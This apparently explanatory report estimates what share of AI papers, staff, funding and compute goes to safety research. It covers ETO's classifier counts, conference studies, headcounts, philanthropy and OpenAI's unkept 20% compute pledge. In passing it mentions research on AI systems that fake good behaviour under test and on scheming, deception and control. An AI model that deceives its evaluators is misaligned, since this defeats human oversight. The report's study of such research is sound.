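# What share of AI research and spending goes to safety

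## What is a safety share, and why do people want to know it?

Most research in artificial intelligence (AI) aims to make computer systems able to do more, such as write longer programs or solve harder problems. People in the field call this capabilities research. Alongside it runs AI safety research, which CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines as research "to identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems". People who argue about AI policy often say that safety gets only a small part of the whole effort. The safety share is the number that would show how small:

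safety share = safety work ÷ all AI work

A safety share is the amount of safety work divided by a total, with both measured in the same unit. Anyone estimating one must choose what counts as safety work, which total to compare it with, the unit and the time period. None of these choices has an obviously right answer, so one careful person's figure for a laboratory can be several times another's.

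Estimates so far use four units: papers, people, money and computing power. Papers are the easiest to count because large databases of publications already exist, but a count of papers leaves out work that companies don't publish. A headcount can include unpublished work, but it counts a researcher with thousands of chips the same as a student with a laptop. Money shows what funders and companies are willing to pay for, but a company's accounts need not list safety separately. Computing power, or compute, is the chip time used to train, study and run AI models. A share of compute understates work that is mainly thinking, writing or small experiments. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that the compute share in its own figures does not directly show the total effort, because safety research usually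 needs much less compute than training a leading model.

The choice of denominator can change the result as much as the choice of unit. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety gets 5% of the laboratory's total compute, but about 9% (5 parts in 55) of its research compute. Both figures are correct, and a critic and a defender of the laboratory could each cite the one that suits them.

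A safety share depends on the period it covers, because AI work comes in bursts. A company that trains a large new model in March and studies its behaviour in April will have a higher safety share in April than in March. Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute covers eight days, 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

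### What counts as safety

People disagree most about the numerator. A broad definition of AI safety covers robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or someone tampers with them), explainability (whether people can tell why it gave an answer), bias and fairness, and the risks from advanced AI. A narrow definition covers only misaligned behaviour (a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend), dangerous capabilities, and severe misuse of advanced AI.

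Testing whether a hiring program marks down applications from women counts as safety research under the broad definition but not the narrow one. The same is true of a method that shows a doctor which part of a scan led a program to flag a possible tumour, and of work that stops a driverless car from misreading a defaced road sign. Testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon counts under both definitions.

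Some estimates fit neither definition. CSET, which calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" for many problems and approaches, looked in its brief for research on robustness, interpretability (the attempt to understand the inner workings of a model) and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want instead of following a fixed target. This includes much work on ordinary image-recognition systems but excludes all legal, political and social research on AI, even when that research addresses a grave risk. CSET also notes that its three areas do not cover all of AI safety.

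Companies define safety work in their own ways. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new research team with one problem to solve: how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. It listed misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance as separate problems that other staff would continue to handle. This scope is even narrower than the narrow definition above, because it excludes severe misuse.

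Mixed-purpose work makes a system both safer and more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. In 2023, OpenAI listed the technique among its current methods for aligning AI, or making it do what people intend. But the same training hours also make the model a better product, because it follows instructions.

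A laboratory's reported safety share can range from 1.25% to 15% in the invented example below, depending on which work counts as safety and which employees are in the total. The laboratory has 100 researchers, of whom 5 do only safety work and 10 do mixed-purpose work. The safety share is 5% if only pure safety work counts, and 15% if mixed-purpose work counts too. If each of the ten spends one day in five on safety, an estimator could instead count them as two full-time equivalents (FTE), which makes the share 7%. An FTE is one person's full-time work, or several people's part-time work that adds up to it. If the laboratory also employs 300 people in sales, operations and other jobs, dividing the strict count of 5 by all 400 employees gives 1.25%.

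### Targets and the evidence behind them

People want to know the safety share partly because they want to change it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. They argued that companies can improve capabilities by training bigger models with more computing power, but that this will probably not solve problems such as overseeing systems that produce false but convincing answers. Those problems therefore need their own research.

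Their evidence for the current share was one sentence, which said that an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. It cited CSET's brief and the Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project whose own figure is about 2%. This estimate counts papers, whereas the target is for money, so comparing the two does not show that safety must grow between 11-fold and 33-fold as a share of the total. The papers also come from universities and companies worldwide, while the target covers the budgets of large companies and public funders. A company that publishes little might spend a great deal on safety, or almost nothing, and the count of papers would be the same.

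The target's numerator is also broad. Bengio and colleagues' list of problems to fund includes robustness, reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect, as well as tests for dangerous capabilities and for AI systems that fake good behaviour while under test. A company could meet the target mostly with projects that fall outside the narrow definition. Bengio and colleagues did not derive the one-third figure from a model of risk. They described it as comparable to what companies and funders spend on capabilities, so it is best read as a claim about parity between the two efforts.

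In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) tried to calculate how much society should spend each year to reduce catastrophic AI risk. Valuing lives at the roughly $10 million each that United States agencies use, he found that spending at least 1% of gross domestic product (GDP) was worthwhile in most of the scenarios he tried, and that the best amount averaged just above 8%. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, put that 1% at more than $310 billion a year, and added that the best amount was zero in about a third of the simulations, where the risk was negligible or the spending did no good. Jones's target is a share of the whole economy, and he did not measure current spending on safety.

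### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A company can also promise a safety share, and people then want to know whether it kept the promise. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to put "20% of the compute we've secured to date" into aligning superintelligent AI over four years.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. For the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, which then had about 25 members. They told him that its compute never came close to the promised 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

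A figure came out two years later, in a New Yorker investigation from April 2026 that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. The four put its actual resources at 1% to 2% of the company's compute, and a researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Members of the team believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

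These accounts all come from insiders, most of them anonymous. Outsiders could not have checked the pledge from its wording, and even the staff could not do so with confidence. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year adding up to 20%, or 1–2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, a team with 1–2% of the compute in its first year was on schedule, and nobody could have shown a breach before the summer of 2027.

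The denominator was just as awkward. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, a fixed quantity whose size it did not state in the announcement. If a hypothetical company starts with 100 units of compute, doubles its stock every year and gives safety 20 units a year, the safety share of its current compute falls from 20% to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, even though the company has kept its promise. For the same reason, the New Yorker's 1–2% can't be compared directly with the pledged 20%, since it appears to be a share of the company's compute while the team existed. Kahn's evidence is more relevant because it uses the pledge's denominator. His sources confirmed that the team never had anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

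OpenAI also did not specify whose compute counted toward the numerator. It called the new Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. The company could in principle have counted compute that those other teams used, while the sources who spoke to reporters were describing only the Superalignment team. Murati's reported remark makes a large unreported contribution from other teams unlikely but does not rule it out.

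### From promises to rules

By 2026 some people wanted to give the safety share legal force as a way of "pacing" AI, which means deliberately delaying when companies reach a given level of capability. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, proposed that the United States government require AI companies to devote a minimum fraction of their compute to safety research, starting at around 5% and possibly rising later to around 25%. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed an earlier step, in which companies would regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and outside customers, and independent auditors would verify the reports. Under such a system, an auditor would have had to establish what OpenAI's 20% figure in 2023 was a percentage of.

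Anthropic has begun to publish such figures, though no law requires it to. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, says the company is doing so because the public and governments need a better view of what happens inside AI companies.

A legal minimum would give companies a motive to relabel their work, and mixed-purpose projects would be the easiest to relabel. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) therefore looks for a definition that would still work when companies reframe what they do to escape it. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety from capabilities at all, since it expects most research to mix the two. It suggests making companies publish the results of whatever they count towards the minimum. A company that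 passed off capabilities research as safety would then pay for all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors.

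## What share of published AI research is about safety?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) estimates that about 2% of AI papers concern safety. Safety is one of the topics in its online Research Almanac, which tracks English-language research on AI and other new technologies. Safety papers are harder to count than robotics papers because no journal, subject category or agreed list identifies them. ETO therefore wrote its own definition and trained a program to apply it to more than a million articles.

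### How ETO counts safety papers

ETO counts work as AI safety research if it aims to make sure that an AI system does its intended job in real use with "minimal adverse side effects". ETO deliberately made this definition broad to capture most of what people might mean by AI safety. It includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, monitoring and control, and testing systems in the settings where people will use them. It also includes work on AI that can work well alongside people, and on training for users and developers if the training affects how a system behaves.

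ETO counts a paper only if safety is its main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of a paper about something else is not enough. General improvements in accuracy don't count, even though more accurate systems are often more reliable. ETO also leaves out research agendas, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and the use of AI to prevent crime or cyberattacks. A method for making an AI system follow utilitarian values would probably count, but a paper arguing that utilitarian ethics is better than duty-based ethics probably would not. Side effects must follow directly from a deployed system, which rules out a paper on how AI might eventually destabilise governments. Public policy papers rarely qualify, so even this broad definition misses some work on the largest risks.

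Staff then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety or not. According to ETO's *Documentation*, other researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles using the same written definition, and they agreed with the staff on 75% of them. A program trained on these labels can't classify borderline articles with much more certainty than the people who labeled them.

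To extend this small set of labels, ETO wrote 83 rules, each a rough test of whether an article is about safety. Most are based on particular words in the title or abstract, or on where and when the article appeared. The other 14 are based on groups of articles with similar wording. ETO used the rules to assign approximate labels to a larger set, which included 15,000 articles that nobody had labeled by hand. It then trained a classifier on these approximate labels, tested it against the staff's own labels, and ran it on all the English-language articles that separate models had identified as being about AI.

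### What ETO found

ETO has twice put safety's share of published AI research at about 2%. In April 2024, its *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. A year later, *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, and the number published each year grew by 312% over that period.

Safety's yearly share of AI articles can rise while the pooled figure stays at 2%, because each figure covers six years and the two periods have five years in common. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that between 2017 and 2022, the period the first figure covers, yearly output of AI articles grew to 2.21 times its starting level (up 121%), while safety output grew to 4.15 times (up 315%). Safety's yearly share therefore rose by a factor of about 1.9. If both kinds of output grew at steady rates, a pooled share of 2% would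 mean about 1.35% in 2017 and 2.5% in 2022.

ETO updated the Almanac in 2026 with data for 2019 to 2024. According to the tables on ETO's *AI safety* page, American organisations produced 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine as roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. These totals give a safety share of about 2.8%, though this is a rough estimate from rounded figures. The rise from 2% may be smaller than it looks, because the first edition's totals, 30,000 out of 1.2 million, come to 2.5% before rounding.

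The share also varies by country. Semafor, a news site, reported from ETO's data in 2024 that safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, but only 1% of those by Chinese authors. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so the second figure covers only part of China's research. The American figure is uncertain too. ETO credited American authors with 40% of safety articles in its first edition, 30% in its second and 21% in its third, although the editions cover mostly the same years. It improved its data on authors' affiliations before the third edition, so at least part of the drop probably comes from better records.

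### Small errors and rare papers

A classifier that is usually right can still give a badly wrong estimate of the share of safety papers if they are rare. If 100 of 10,000 AI papers are about safety, a classifier that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 80 safety papers and 99 others, or 179 in total. The estimated share would be about 1.8%, nearly twice the true share of 1%, and more than half of the flagged papers would not be about safety.

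ETO's classifier found 79.8% of the safety articles in its test set, and 73.1% of the articles it flagged there were about safety. The 73.1% figure does not apply to AI research as a whole, because safety articles were much more common in the test set. ETO chose the articles for labelling partly from conferences and workshops where safety papers are common, and the classifier's accuracy scores imply that about 30% of the test articles were about safety. When only about 2% of articles are about safety, there are many more unrelated articles that could be wrongly flagged for each real safety article.

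Ordinary AI papers should also be easier to reject than the borderline ones in the test set. ETO's scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the test papers that were not about safety. It must wrongly flag a far smaller share of AI research as a whole, since it flags only about 2% of all papers in total. ETO acknowledges some false flags but doesn't give a rate for ordinary papers, and the true share of safety papers depends heavily on that rate. The table assumes that the classifier flags 2% of papers and finds 80% of real safety papers.

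| Other papers wrongly flagged | True safety share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 1.5% | 0.6% |

ETO's data therefore support "a few percent at most" better than exactly 2%. Outsiders could narrow the range by reading a few hundred randomly chosen flagged papers, since ETO publishes its label for each work in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research.

### Papers at the leading conferences

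*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, covers fewer but more recent papers. It includes all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted them into four classes by title and abstract. The safety class covers misalignment and the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Fairness has its own class, as does work on truthfulness, reliability and explainability, so the safety class excludes much of what ETO counts as safety.

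The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. As with ETO's figures, the pooled share hides a rise.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

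The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS had not yet taken place. This probably makes little difference to the share, which is similar at all three conferences.

False positives are less of a concern here than in ETO's count. The model classified only 0.3% of the 2019 papers as safety research, so at most 0.3% of that year's papers could be wrongly included. But it may have missed many safety papers, and because the count starts at nine papers, even a few misses would change the growth rate a lot.

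The largest topic is interpretability, with 657 papers. It is followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), which means resisting inputs designed to fool a system, and red-teaming (286), which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. These four topics make up almost three-quarters of the total. Without alignment training, which is largely mixed-purpose work, the pooled share falls from 4.2% to 3.4%. Some people would also leave out interpretability, because understanding a model can help its developers improve it. Leaving out both lowers the share to 2.2%.

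Several topics that feature heavily in debates about catastrophic risk hardly appear. The study found 55 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception by AI systems, 9 on control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned) and 3 on biological risks. Together they make up less than 0.2% of all accepted papers. The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where researchers may be publishing this work. The study acknowledges that a large part of safety research appears in these formats, and presents its figures as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research.

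To find out who was behind the safety papers, researchers searched the full texts for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check each match. The list included companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers they could retrieve (about 16%) had a link to a name on the list, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, and the list may have gaps, but neither seems likely to account for the other 804 papers.

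So most of the growth came from people outside the recognised safety organisations. Mainstream researchers may now take these problems seriously, or safety may have become a popular label for work they would have done anyway, such as finding out how a language model stores facts. The study cannot separate the two explanations because it did not score how much each paper would reduce serious risks. It considered such a score, but language models were poor at judging it and people could disagree about it too.

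### A flat share at the same conferences

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found no such rise in the share of papers on "responsible AI", a broad category that includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as security and safety. A keyword search of papers at six conferences, including the same three, found 1,521 responsible-AI papers in 2025, up from 329 in 2019. But these papers made up about 8% of the total at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025, a share that the report describes as flat since 2019.

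The broader definition explains only part of the difference. Within responsible AI, Stanford HAI counted 162 papers on security and safety in 2019 and 641 in 2025, a fourfold rise. The LessWrong study's count rose more than 80-fold over the same years, from 9 to 744. The two counts are similar for 2025 but very different for 2019, and the three extra conferences in Stanford's count seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

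A likely explanation is that the older papers studied older systems. In 2019, security researchers often looked for ways to fool image classifiers. A keyword search can pick up this work, but the work has little to do with misalignment or frontier AI. By 2025, many were trying to make chatbots break their own rules, which fits the LessWrong study's safety class much better. If so, part of the 25-fold rise in share came from researchers asking the same kinds of question about newer models. Interest in the risks of advanced AI has clearly grown, but the 2019 figure of 0.3% understates how much related research already existed.

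### Why the narrower definition gives the higher share

The LessWrong study's 8.3% share is higher than ETO's 2%, despite its narrower definition of safety, mostly because the two figures cover different years. At the three conferences, 215 of the 22,661 papers accepted from 2019 to 2023 were about safety, or just under 1%. That is about half of ETO's share for 2018 to 2023, as expected from a narrower definition. The high shares all come from 2024 and later, and ETO's published percentages stop at 2023.

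The denominators also differ. The three conferences mainly publish research on machine-learning methods, whereas ETO's total includes every English-language article that its models classify as AI, such as a hospital's test of a program that reads scans. Researchers in applied fields often use an existing method and have little reason to make safety their main subject, which lowers ETO's share. Removing all the medical articles from the denominator would raise the estimate for 2019 to 2024 only from about 2.8% to 3.1%, even if none of the safety articles were medical. Other applied fields would lower the share further, but ETO's published figures don't show by how much.

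The conference figures are better for judging how much attention the builders of new AI methods give to advanced risks, and ETO's are better for AI research as a whole, including its many everyday uses.

### What a count of papers leaves out

ETO covers only public research, and Semafor noted that big technology companies have published fewer papers since ChatGPT made AI a consumer business. Safety will make up a larger share of a company's papers than of its work if the company publishes its safety research but hides its capabilities research, and a smaller share if it keeps its safety methods secret.

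ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. It does include Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances and had 93 articles. Including Bosch is reasonable under a definition of safety that covers reliable driving systems, but the list gives almost no information about who works on the risks of advanced AI.

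Researchers also publish a good deal of safety work as blog posts. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, another LessWrong post, describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers and acknowledges that blog posts are under-represented in it. The project began with about 350 known safety papers and added others that cited at least three of them, provided that Anthropic's model Claude was confident they were about safety. This method favours work that resembles the starting papers and tends to miss blog posts. Readers quickly suggested missing forum posts and articles from research websites.

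A count gives every paper the same weight, whether it took one student a month or a large team a year. Citations are one way to adjust for this. ETO found that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had an average of 28 citations, against 16 for all AI articles, so safety's 2% share of articles would be about 3.5% of citations. But people also cite a paper because it is fashionable or because they disagree with it, so citations measure attention better than quality.

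The person who compiled the LessWrong database doubted that most of the papers in it were substantive, and thought that academics often write them to build a reputation. This person was new to the field and did not test that impression. Capabilities papers could have the same problem, in which case weak work would inflate both the safety count and the total, and the share might still be about right. Even then, the number of safety papers would be a poor guide to progress on safety.

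## How many people and how much money go to AI safety?

EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page, estimates that 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on AI safety in 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Both numbers come from lists of organisations that one researcher compiled in September 2025. The same researcher had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022, so the field appears to have nearly tripled in three years.

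### Counting by organisation

The researcher looked for safety organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, then estimated the number of staff at each from its website. The list of technical safety organisations has 70 entries, and those still open have an estimated 620 full-time equivalent staff in total. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has the most, with 50. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15.

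The company figures are weak. The researcher estimated how many full-time people it would take to produce what each company's safety teams publish, such as research agendas. A company that keeps its safety research to itself will therefore look small, as it does in a count of papers. The researcher counted only teams that work on safety full-time, and acknowledged that many other employees might do some safety work. One person who had kept similar lists for years guessed that, weighted by talent, about 55% of the safety people in effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of the field's staff, work at Anthropic. Anthropic's 40 people are only 6% of the technical list. The two percentages cover different groups, and talent is a matter of opinion, but a gap that wide suggests that 40 is too low.

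The list also counts Apart Research, a safety research group, twice by mistake, once with 10 people and once with 40. Deleting one entry barely changes the technical total, which falls to 610 or 580.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a more serious objection: the lists count people at safety organisations, but many academics work on safety in groups that don't use the label. Several Chinese institutes were missing, and the critic's own centre was listed with 10 FTEs when it had about 18. But the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge had 25 FTEs on the non-technical list, and one of its members thought that perhaps only a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of advanced AI.

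The researcher accepted both points, offered to lower the Cambridge figure, and considered adding an "other" category for people outside safety organisations. The critic from Berkeley expected the undercount to be larger than the overcount. That is probably right, because the overcount can't exceed the number of people counted at the listed organisations, while the number of people missing from the list has no such limit. About 84% of the safety conference papers checked for 2026 had no link to a recognised safety organisation or funder, which also suggests a larger undercount.

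The growth since 2022 is uncertain too. Organisations on the technical list that already existed in 2022 have about 400 FTEs in total, but the estimate for the whole technical field that year was 300. Either these organisations have grown since, or the 2022 estimate missed some of them. We can't tell which from the list, because it gives only one staff figure for each organisation.

None of this yields a safety share, because the researcher did not count everyone who works on AI.

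### Safety staff at the leading companies

The safety share is easier to calculate inside a company because total staff numbers are often available. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's short summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, reports about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

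Mentat notes that Olson does not disclose the counting method and that the column does not define a "safety" role. Alignment research, red-teaming, policing users and writing policy are different jobs, and a count could include all of them or only the first. The numbers also vary widely around the average, from two or three people at xAI to roughly 200 at OpenAI.

OpenAI had 15 technical safety FTEs on the September 2025 list and 200 safety staff in Olson's column six months later. It is very unlikely to have expanded its safety staff 13-fold in that time. The 15 is a guess at the size of its full-time research teams, and the 200 probably includes people who build safeguards for products. Using 15 instead of 200 would cut the combined share for the four companies from 3.4% to 1.7%.

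Olson's total also includes employees who do no AI research. If only half of the 11,000 were researchers and engineers, and all the safety staff were among them, the share would be 6.8%.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tried asking the companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it surveyed them on the number of full-time-equivalent technical staff on each team working mainly on safety research. It told them to count each person once and to separate immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, from longer-term research. Answers in that form would have resolved much of the confusion about the 15 and the 200.

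Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a headcount. It reported "10+" people at a safety centre that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, without saying how many people worked on them. Anthropic and Meta also named teams but gave no headcounts.

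OpenAI's answer was soon out of date. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. In July, OpenAI put safety and research under one vice-president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If safety researchers move into general research groups, outsiders can no longer count them by looking for teams with "safety" in the name, so they can't tell whether the safety share is unchanged or the company has moved people to other work.

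Departures can reduce the number of safety staff just as quickly. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a former OpenAI researcher said that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks) had left.

### What philanthropists give

Philanthropists publish better figures than companies do. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has funded AI safety since 2015. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping new organisations start). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

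Technical research alone gets much less. Coefficient Giving made $46 million in technical AI safety grants in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The 2025 figure is about 45% of the $351 million, so estimates of the funder's giving that year can differ by a factor of more than two, depending on whether they count only technical research.

Estimates of this funding go out of date fast. The March 2026 letter warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but in August alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. That also exceeds the $336 million that Longterm Wiki gives for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 (12% of its total giving), though the wiki may count fewer kinds of grant. EA Crux Project puts all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024 at $110–130 million,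 which is less than Coefficient Giving says it committed by itself.

A grant commitment can also cover several years of spending. The recent grants that Coefficient Giving describes include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Together they add $138 million to the commitments, but only about $58 million a year to the two organisations' budgets. If every grant ran for two years and paid out half in each, commitments of $351 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026 would mean about $675 million of spending in 2026.

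The headcount is a rough check on the 2025 figure. The September 2025 list has about 480 technical FTEs outside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and the UK institute. Dividing Coefficient Giving's $157 million among them gives about $330,000 each, a believable cost for a researcher with overheads and some computing. Many of these groups have other income, so the comparison is loose, but the figures are compatible.

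Funding for AI safety could triple without the number of people working on it tripling. Redwood had 10 full-time-equivalent staff on the list, and its new grant is worth at least $3.5 million a year for each of them. Redwood will presumably hire, but Coefficient Giving also encourages the groups it funds to spend more on computing power and pay higher salaries.

### Companies, governments and elections

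The leading AI companies do not publish safety budgets. Google DeepMind has no separate budget line for safety research, according to EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*. Anthropic reports how it divides its computing power, but that does not show what it pays its safety staff.

Olson's headcount allows a guess at the companies' spending on people. If each of the 373 cost $1 million a year, the total would be $373 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. If each cost $3 million, it would be $1.1 billion. Those rates are assumptions, but Coefficient Giving says that some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. Adding computing power would raise the total. Companies therefore probably spend at least as much on safety as philanthropies do, and a total that leaves out company spending could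 be less than half the true figure.

OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has made a much larger commitment of an initial $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", according to OpenAI's survey answers to the Future of Life Institute. The foundation plans to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year of March 2026. AI resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, but OpenAI did not say how much of the $1 billion would go to safety research. A tenth would be $100 million, and half would be more than Coefficient Giving committed to its whole AI safety portfolio in 2025.

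Governments also fund safety work. Across both September 2025 lists, the UK AI Security Institute has 75 FTEs, the European AI Office has 50 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 10. These staff estimates don't directly indicate budgets, because testing advanced models also requires computing power. The money totals below exclude government spending.

Safety advocates have also begun to spend heavily on elections. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on American races in the 2026 election cycle. This money pays for campaigns, so it does not belong in a total for safety research. It could belong in a wider total for all efforts to reduce AI risk, but then the denominator should also include the industry's political spending, such as that of Leading the Future, a political fund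 backed by technology executives and investors. Including the $48 million would make little difference, because over a two-year cycle it comes to $24 million a year, about 7% of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

| Source of money | Amount | Period | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety only | $157 million | 2025 | Grants |
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351 million | 2025 | Commitments |
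| Coefficient Giving, same areas | Over $1 billion | 2026 | Expected commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation, health and AI resilience together | At least $1 billion | Year from March 2026 | Pledge |
| Safety groups and donors, US elections | $48 million | 2026 cycle | Spending |
| Leading AI companies, own safety work | Not published | – | – |

Adding up the rows would give a meaningless total because the first row is probably part of the second, the pledge includes money for curing disease, and the periods overlap.

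### The denominator and the 10,000-to-1 ratio

Whether Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 looks large or tiny depends on the total it is compared with. The estimate of Google DeepMind's budget and the figure for capital spending at Alphabet, Google's parent company, come from EA Crux Project.

| Total | Amount | $351 million as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All of Coefficient Giving's grants, 2025 | Over $1 billion | Up to 35% |
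| Google DeepMind's yearly budget, estimated | $8–12 billion | 2.9–4.4% |
| A round figure for AI spending | $100 billion | 0.35% |
| Alphabet's planned capital spending, 2025 | $75 billion | 0.47% |

Only the first row is a true safety share, because it is the only one whose numerator is part of its denominator. The others compare a charity's grants with money that companies spend on themselves. Capital spending is an especially poor denominator for research, because it pays for data centres that also serve customers. Still, $100 billion is probably too low for the whole world, since one company planned capital spending of three-quarters of that in a year.

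Google DeepMind does not publish a safety budget, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its spending goes to safety or how far it is from the one-third target that Bengio and colleagues proposed. Meeting that target would take about $2.7–4 billion a year on the company's estimated budget, several times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the entire field in 2026.

The commonly quoted amounts, $100 billion a year for making AI more capable and $250–400 million for safety, give a ratio of 250–400 to 1. People often repeat a ratio of 10,000 to 1, but with $100 billion going to capabilities, that would mean the whole world spent only $10 million on safety. Coefficient Giving's technical grants alone were more than four times that in 2024.

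If safety spending is the $351 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, total AI spending would have to be $3.5 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the American economy, for safety's share to be as low as 1 dollar in 10,000. Counting only the $157 million for technical research, the narrowest figure in the table, total spending would still have to be about $1.6 trillion. Both calculations assume that the companies spend nothing on safety themselves. Adding the guess of $373 million for their safety staff to Coefficient Giving's $351 million gives $724 million, or about 1 dollar in 140 if total AI spending is $100 billion and 1 in 690 if it is $500 billion.

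## What share of a company's computing power goes to safety, and what counts?

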